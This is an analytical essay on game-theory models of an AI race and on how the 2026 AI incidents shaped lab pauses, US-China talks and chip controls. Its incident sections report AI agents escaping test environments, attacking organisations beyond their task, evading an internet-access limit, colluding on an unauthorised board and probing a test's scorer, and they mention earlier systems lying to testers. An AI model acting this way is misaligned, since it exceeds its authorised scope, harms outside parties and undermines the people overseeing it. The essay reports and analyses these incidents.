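In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one state can be ahead. They aim to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. A safe win is worth 1. The loser gets between 0 and 1, depending on the "winner's advantage", and gets nothing when that advantage is 1. Racing raises a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no risk of its own.

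Their key quantity is the cost of losing control, measured in multiples of a safe win. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | Cost above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | Moderate (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
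| 0.7 | Low (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If leaders expect a disaster to do less harm than the first threshold, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between the two thresholds the states are in a trust dilemma, and above the second both pause. An alarming demonstration would raise the harm leaders expect. The table shows that other changes could help too. If the prize for winning shrinks, or if nobody is sure what it takes to build superintelligence, a smaller expected harm is enough.

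A large gap between the states produces a further outcome, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the follower races. Suppose, with the first row's settings, that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and that a disaster is twice as costly as a win is valuable. The leader does better to pause whatever the follower does, since it will probably win anyway. The follower does better to race, and would join a pause only if it thought the disaster at least 3.6 times as costly. One warning could therefore stop the leader without stopping the follower.

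In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a state can pause and still win, and somebody always wins, so what they call a mutual "moratorium" is closer to two careful projects than to a halt. This partly explains why the follower is reluctant to pause, since it would probably lose a careful race as well. They also treat danger and speed as a single choice, so a state that takes more risk always moves faster. But a real demonstration might show that racing was more dangerous than people thought without making it faster.

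They also argue that fear of losing control is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, President Biden's order on AI safety, and a declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. Trump revoked the order more than a year before their paper appeared, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

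Several things they leave out would probably make restraint harder. They expect more players to narrow the range in which a pause makes sense, and Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence. Domestic politics could also work against restraint, since an American president who faces an election every four years may prefer a short-term win.

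### Cheating, timing and promises

Two rivals who both want to hold back still have to worry about cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes this problem. Keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning a race might be worth 2. Suppose that losing and disaster are both worth nothing. If a state breaks the agreement and its rival finds out quickly, the cheater has about an even chance of winning. Cheating is then worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 before counting the risk of disaster, so any such risk is enough to deter it. If the rival finds out slowly and the cheater's chance rises to 80 per cent, cheating is worth 1.6 before counting that risk, which would have to exceed 37.5 per cent to deter it. Better monitoring can therefore deter cheating even when states are less alarmed about disaster.

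*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models the race as many rounds. In each round a player gets 2.4 for developing unsafely while the other is safe, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe, and 0.6 for being safe while the other is not. A single round is not a dilemma, because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. The dilemma comes from the risk of disaster, which builds up over the race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 in total, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Safety is therefore better for both once the accumulated risk passes about 13 per cent, although developing unsafely still gets a player more in every round.

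In this game, only the player who takes the risk suffers the disaster, which ought to make caution easier. Even so, falling behind drove players to develop unsafely. Together with the Subversion case, this suggests that a warning will have the least effect on whoever is behind.

Two studies from the research organisation RAND also treat the race as unfolding over time. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon include the returns that states earn from AI along the way, which give states a reason to keep going that the simple model omits. They also include states' beliefs about the costs of AI and about when general AI will arrive. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that they could create conditions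 for cooperation.

Attacking a rival is harder to model. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI would ever give one country permanent dominance, but think a state that expected a rival to gain it might start a war to prevent it. They ask whether the United States could credibly promise never to use AI to destroy another country's independence. A credible promise would lower *L* in the simple model. In the alarm case, cutting *L* from 10 to 6 would be enough for each state to hold back regardless of what the other did.

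Patell and Guest see two main obstacles to such a promise. The United States would make it while other countries could still punish cheating, but would have to keep it after they no longer could. A later government might also want different things. Public commitments usually bind leaders because breaking them is embarrassing, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest still think a partial promise could help, because a rival that is unsure whether dominance is possible needs less reassurance.

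### The hope for a warning shot

Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal (2024) open *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?* by noting the hope that a warning shot would help humanity. People who share this hope sometimes cite Sputnik, which moved Congress to act within a year, although earlier Soviet advances had made little impression on the public. They argue that governments ignore forecasts but respond to shocks, so an AI shock could finally produce serious safety rules.

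Sputnik is good evidence that a shock can make a government act quickly, but poor evidence that it will make a government act cautiously. In the model's terms, Sputnik raised *W* and *L* but did not change the chance of disaster. Castle Bravo is a better precedent for restraint, though the restraint came slowly.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) rejects the hope that a "Chernobyl moment", a limited disaster, would lead countries to cooperate. The paper assumes that the loser of the race gets almost nothing. It accepts that a warning shot might convince everyone that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. But the disaster would hit the loser as well as the winner, so the pressure to win the race would hardly change. The second condition of the simple model gives the same result if a second racer adds no danger. In that case *p2* equals *p1*, and the size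 of the disaster makes no difference to a state whose rival is racing.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this situation the "suicide region". Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first, so the rational move is to ignore the risk.

That conclusion depends on how much winning is worth. If a state values winning as highly as it fears disaster, it gains by racing against a rival that holds back, unless disaster is certain. If winning is worth a tenth as much, a risk of just over 10 per cent deters it. The Lowy Institute article and Katzke and Futerman therefore disagree less about logic than about whether leaders would see defeat as comparable to extinction. Some might. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold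 War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* allows one exception. A warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause or requiring the winner to share its profits. Optimists could fairly reply that they only hoped a frightening event would get such rules passed, not that it would end the race by itself.

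### Would people agree on what had happened?

The simple model also assumes that both states read the event correctly. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives reasons to doubt this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book and want to halt work on superintelligence, argue that an AI weak enough for its developers to stop is unlikely to do anything unmistakably alarming. AI systems had already lied to testers and tried to escape in laboratory settings, but this drew little reaction, partly because the tests were contrived and the behaviour was rare. Yudkowsky and Soares expect slightly more competent attempts to seem like old news. Developers also have an incentive to play down bad evidence. The page dates from August 2025, before the more serious incidents of 2026.

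They contrast this with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and fixed it. AI companies can't trace a fault this way, so they retrain a misbehaving system until the behaviour becomes rare. People have more room to argue about what a disaster means when nobody can explain it.

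In the alarm case, a state needs to be fairly sure of the alarming interpretation before it changes course. If it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the danger is 20 per cent, and otherwise keeps the baseline figure of 2 per cent, its overall estimate of the danger is 8 per cent. Racing alone then has an expected loss of 8 and a gain of 10, so it would still race. Holding back would make sense only if it gave the alarming interpretation a chance of about 44 per cent or more. Its rival has to be convinced too, and each has to know that the other is worried. If only one state takes the alarm seriously, the other will race, and the alarmed state will do slightly better to race as well.

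People may also accept that something terrible has happened and draw the wrong lesson. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say the problem was AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build better defences. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, they might say the AI was too stupid to notice and they needed to build a smarter one. A cyberattack would also invite calls for better AI defences, since an AI that finds a security hole for an attacker can also find it for a defender.

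Yudkowsky and Soares also point to COVID. Experts still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. By August 2025, the possibility that it did had not ended research that makes viruses more dangerous, though the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. This is strong evidence that a huge disaster can leave a suspected cause largely unregulated. It is weaker evidence about an AI disaster with an obvious cause, because doubt about the pandemic's origin gave people a reason not to act.

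Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is more hopeful. After the attacks of September 2001, officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the attacks to justify a war, although Iraq had little to do with them. A minor AI disaster could likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence, even if the system involved was nothing like a superintelligence, provided that people in several governments already had the ban ready. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that campaigners should prepare now. This fits the idea of a policy window, but people who want to race can prepare too, and they may be the ones with proposals ready after a shock.

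### Blame and the belief that one's own side is safer

After an accident, the easiest response for others is to blame the developer responsible. After Chernobyl, Western nuclear companies could correctly say that the Soviet reactor had an unsafe design and no containment building like theirs, and this argument helped them keep running their own reactors. An AI company or government could likewise treat a rival's accident as proof that the rival was careless.

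It might matter little whether the careless party was a company or a state. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's work on AlphaGo to American state power. If Chinese officials saw an American AI accident the same way, they would blame the American system as a whole, and Americans might likewise blame China's system for a Chinese accident.

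In the alarm case, both states put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent if either races alone. Suppose instead that each puts it at 5 per cent if it races alone and 35 per cent if its rival does, so that the average is the same. Each now expects to score 10 − 5 = 5 by racing against a state that holds back. If the rival races, each would rather join in (−27) than be left behind (−45). Both therefore race, and joining a rival's race is worth 18 points more than staying out, compared with 7 in the baseline. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the same result with a more elaborate model, in which a warning shot speeds up the race if each side believes it is the safer one.

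Aschenbrenner defended this belief in 2024, arguing that a healthy American lead would improve safety. The leader could "cash in" part of its lead to spend more time making the system safe, and could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. This argument has some merit if the less careful state will build the system anyway, since a leader could stop for six months without being overtaken if it were a year ahead, but not if it were only a week ahead.

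Rendall and colleagues doubt Aschenbrenner's scenario. He has to assume that China would neither attack before the system was finished nor refuse the American rules afterwards, and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. But the Trump administration had announced that it wanted global dominance and had shown little concern about control. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home, and a lead can disappear if spies copy the system.

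Both states can also believe that their own laboratories are the safer ones, but at most one can be right. Even if one is, the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, as Rendall and colleagues note, so a state's confidence in its own laboratories is a poor reason to relax.

Where the accident happens could therefore matter as much as its size. An accident in China or the United States would give people in the other country one more reason to think that they should be the ones to build the system. An accident in a country's own laboratories would be harder to use as an argument for racing, though its officials could still blame one company.

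## Did the AI incidents of 2026 lead to racing or restraint?

Within a few months in 2026, AI developers produced both capability demonstrations and alarming ones. Some new models were very good at breaking into computers, and some broke into real organisations during tests. The companies responsible held back for a while. Governments held back much less, and most of what they did about AI that autumn had other causes as well.

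### What the models could do

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that found security holes and escaped its test environment. OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach "Critical", the highest grade on its scale of how dangerous a model's abilities are. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level for cyberattacks. Two days later OpenAI began supplying Astra to selected customers, but kept the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

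Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. Because the safeguards are normally on, these figures can't show how often the model would do this for customers. They suggest that, at least in this test, the more capable model was more likely to exceed its instructions.

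### What the models did during tests

Between 11 and 13 July attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, and these had been taking a test of their hacking skills. The research group METR investigated and published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

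On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. It had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round a limit on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

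Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2025 that people ignored earlier warnings partly because the tests were contrived. That reason did not apply to the 2026 incidents, in which AI agents attacked real organisations and the developers admitted it. But no injuries have been reported, and the public could not see the danger as it could see the sick crew of the *Lucky Dragon* in 1954.

### The laboratories' pauses

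The companies reacted within weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Response | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI stops internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter controls | Signs of Astra's hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release | The Hugging Face break-in |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Its own models' intrusions |
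| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | The agent's escape on 20 September |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Of all the responses, these can most safely be traced to incidents. The dates fit, and the companies paused the kinds of training and testing in which their agents had misbehaved. Reports differ on which incident prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India tied it to the escape on 20 September, and the Associated Press to the probing of government websites.

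The pauses in August changed little. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a planned release while competitors were free to go ahead with theirs. A company in that position also has ordinary reasons to stop, since it could be liable for the damage and customers don't want a model that strays from its task. An alarming demonstration restrains its builder partly for these reasons, which would matter less to a company watching a rival's accident.

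On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds advanced models, wrote that "Dario is right". Three days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had already delayed a model over safety.

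The essay therefore led to a promise of outside evaluators at two companies, but no promise to slow down. A general slowdown would also tend to preserve a leading company's lead, which is a reason for caution about the second step, though letting outsiders watch its work is a real burden for a company.

### Washington after Mythos and after the break-ins

The American government's most concrete measure came before the summer's incidents. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, describes a June executive order meant to give the government more visibility into AI models before their release. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, carried it out. He had helped lead the response to Mythos in the spring, and he clashed with others in the administration and the industry over how to increase oversight without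 burdensome rules. Mythos probably had a good deal to do with the order. Because the model was American, officials could not respond by telling American companies to catch up, but they could ask to see the next one earlier.

The break-ins produced a softer response. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let in outside evaluators, so the main effect was to bring in companies that had not. The accord came a little over two weeks after Amodei's essay and a few days after news of OpenAI's second pause, so the incidents very likely contributed to it. It also suited the companies, because a voluntary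 accord can weaken the case for a law.

On 26 September, the day after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The following day Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in warfare, but Congress had not passed either by late November.

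### The September summit

During Xi's visit, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists both. It calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", says they will cover risks and benefits, and puts the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also lists both but calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term. Beijing replied only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

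The United States and China reached their agreement on an AI channel about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Moscow and Washington took about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on their hotline. But the hotline was a specific piece of equipment, while the scope and workings of the AI channel were still unclear in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the channel.

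Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* reported on 21 September 2026 that Chinese and American negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the discussion, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. AI is seventh in the Chinese list of eight outcomes, after a $30 billion arrangement on tariffs and cooperation against drugs.

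The incidents probably influenced the agenda of the US-China talks more than the decision to meet. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said that future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Uncontrollable agents would have been an unusual topic for a tariff negotiation a year earlier. But Trump and Xi had already met in May and had other reasons to meet again, and without those meetings the two rival governments probably would not have agreed on a channel so quickly.

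### Guardrails in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. In the days around the meeting, Trump seemed to argue both for and against regulating AI. At the summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders as far apart. The next day, in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. He also told Fox News that he wanted moderate rules, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars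 of value".

Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this was in no written statement released after the talks. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is compatible with it but much vaguer:

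| Subject | American officials | Chinese account of the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guardrails | Trump says the two leaders have agreed to them | Not mentioned |
| AI in the armed forces | Bessent says humans must always take part in major decisions | Not mentioned |
| Human control in general | Covered by Bessent's remarks on the armed forces | Xi wants AI to remain always under human control |
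| Safety risks | Trump says both want moderate rules for safety | Xi wants better communication and coordination |
| Chip controls | Bessent says Trump took "a very firm line" | Not mentioned |

Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since Chinese readouts often omit what the other side has announced. But Beijing has not publicly committed to the understanding, so it would face few consequences for ignoring it later.

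The understanding satisfies two of the conditions that earlier agreements met. It is narrow, and neither side has to give up much, because neither has said that it wants machines to start a war. But compliance would be very difficult to check. An outsider can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere but can't see whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation or just approved it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how to monitor compliance or what counts as a major action. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. Commanders in a hurry could come to rely on the machine even if a human formally makes the decision.

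Bessent did not treat any of this as a reason to slow down. He told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. He may have been thinking of criminals and foreign hackers who use Chinese models, but he left out the best-documented intrusions of the year, which came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own systems. In the payoff model, his belief that the danger lay in the rival's laboratories strengthened the case for racing.

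### The chip rule

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Existing controls restricted direct sales, but a Chinese firm could rent the same computing power in another country. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

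This measure could change more in practice than the summit's promises about AI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after a July visit to a large AI conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese companies still trained their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. It describes Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the best international ones. If the United States can enforce the rule, it will cut off the main route by which Chinese laboratories keep up. I would count the rule as racing, because it would slow AI development only in China and is meant to protect the American lead.

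AsiaOne traces the effort to close such loopholes to a scandal. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia and an ally of Trump, resigned in November after the disclosure of his affair with a woman whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China and who is accused of smuggling Nvidia chips there. The idea probably predates the scandal. In July Graylin and colleagues already expected the department to replace an earlier chip rule by the end of the fiscal year, and Congress was considering a bill to tighten the controls. American officials had also just been alarmed by Kimi K3 and had accused its maker of breaking the existing controls. The scandal seems to have given new force to a policy that some officials already wanted, as Sputnik did for the missile programmes. Neither the scandal nor these earlier efforts had much to do with AI agents getting out of control.

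Under the rule, Chinese customers could still buy some chips with a licence, the best of which was Nvidia's H200. Trump said that he wanted China to have only "older chips", but added that China would make its own if it could not buy them. Bessent and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had disagreed over how much to sell. Reuters reported that the administration was also considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models.

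### The November outages

In the week before 18 November, computer failures disrupted much of American life. Reuters' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism* lists a nationwide halt to air travel, a Microsoft failure that affected e-mail, and a temporary disruption to the network of the National Security Agency, the main American electronic spying agency. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights. On 19 November the administration replaced Cairncross, the White House cyber director.

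On 18 November the top American intelligence official said that these were separate failures related to maintenance and technical changes, and denied that they were a coordinated attack or the work of a foreign state. Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that companies had probably been rushing to repair newly discovered software flaws, which advanced AI tools had made easier to find. The Wall Street Journal stated outright that repairs to flaws identified by AI had caused the failures.

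These explanations are compatible, because a hurried repair is a technical change. AI was probably involved indirectly, by finding the holes that people were fixing when they broke things. There is no good evidence that an AI system attacked anything in this case. However, none of the three reports links a particular failure to a particular repair, and the government had reason to prefer the most mundane explanation.

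If the experts are right, the November outages that affected travellers and bank customers were a side effect of the race between attackers and defenders, which Mythos made more urgent. Project Glasswing was meant to get software repaired early, but hurried repairs can also cause disruption.

It is hard to tell how well the outages served as a warning. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked the administration to explain them, and Democrats complained that it was slow to do so and too deferential to technology companies. The immediate result was that Trump replaced Cairncross. He made his announcement about guardrails a day later, and WGCU mentions the outages as background to it. But he had also just met Xi, who had asked for cooperation on safety, and his party had just lost both houses of Congress in an election in which many voters in both parties opposed unlimited building of data centres.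 The meeting seems the most likely trigger, because joint guardrails need Xi's agreement. At the announcement, Trump was still pressing for more data centres, and he threatened to penalise American companies that built them abroad.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control to systems far more capable than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Wang had earlier warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI.

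### What China did

Chinese leaders spoke more warmly about restraint than Trump did. On 23 October Wang Yi, the foreign minister, called for the two countries to discuss rules and standards that would apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role. These positions require Beijing to give up fairly little, since worldwide rules would bind the American companies that are ahead, and China has a vote at the UN but not in a White House accord.

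China's main institutional step, the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, was not a response to the incidents. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, the same day that Hugging Face disclosed its break-in and before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the culprits. The organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai and no major Western democracy among its members. Its main work is helping developing countries with training and equipment. Graylin suspects that Beijing also wants it to set standards before the UN does, but thinks its actual programme would fit with the UN's.

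Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of obeying the government's rules, which deal mainly with security and the control of information, such as keeping politically sensitive material out of a chatbot's answers. The companies gave little priority to the danger of losing control of a system, though some Chinese safety institutes were paying it more attention. He made these observations in July, before the worst news from the United States came out, so they can't show what that news changed in China. No Chinese company seems to have announced a pause like OpenAI's since then, perhaps partly because the accidents happened outside China.

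Several of the people Graylin met said that American chip controls made Chinese AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power would cut back on testing. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, and the November rule will make the shortage worse. They also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. The request he heard most often was for Washington to remove Chinese firms from its sanctions and export-control lists.

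In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced AI models. Such limits would sharply change the open approach that made DeepSeek and Kimi K3 famous. If the reports are right, the motive might be safety or, as with the American controls, keeping valuable technology at home. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, so the plan may be narrow or still in dispute.

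Beijing's reply to the chip rule was more openly competitive. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November and that its foreign and commerce ministries both objected. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also said Chinese firms were ordering few H200 chips because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were many years behind. A Treasury secretary defending his government's chip policy would be inclined to say that, but Graylin's account of Huawei supports his view.

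Graylin did find one proposal that could lead to the narrow kind of restraint. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies signed an agreement to prevent dangerous incidents at sea, although each expected the other to remain an adversary. Participants at a session in Shanghai suggested a similar agreement for AI, with common definitions of an incident, a standard reporting form, and tests that both countries would recognise. Several Chinese contacts also favoured an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear inspectors. These ideas would not require either country to stop building anything, and they would give both countries something definite to report through the incident channel agreed in September.

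### The talks that were due next

According to UDN, the two governments set their next AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing for it as part of the trade talks. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that an important measure of success was whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements.

Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for that meeting. The two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January, and officials expected the leaders to discuss extending it in Miami. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that he did not expect great progress and that stability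 would be enough.
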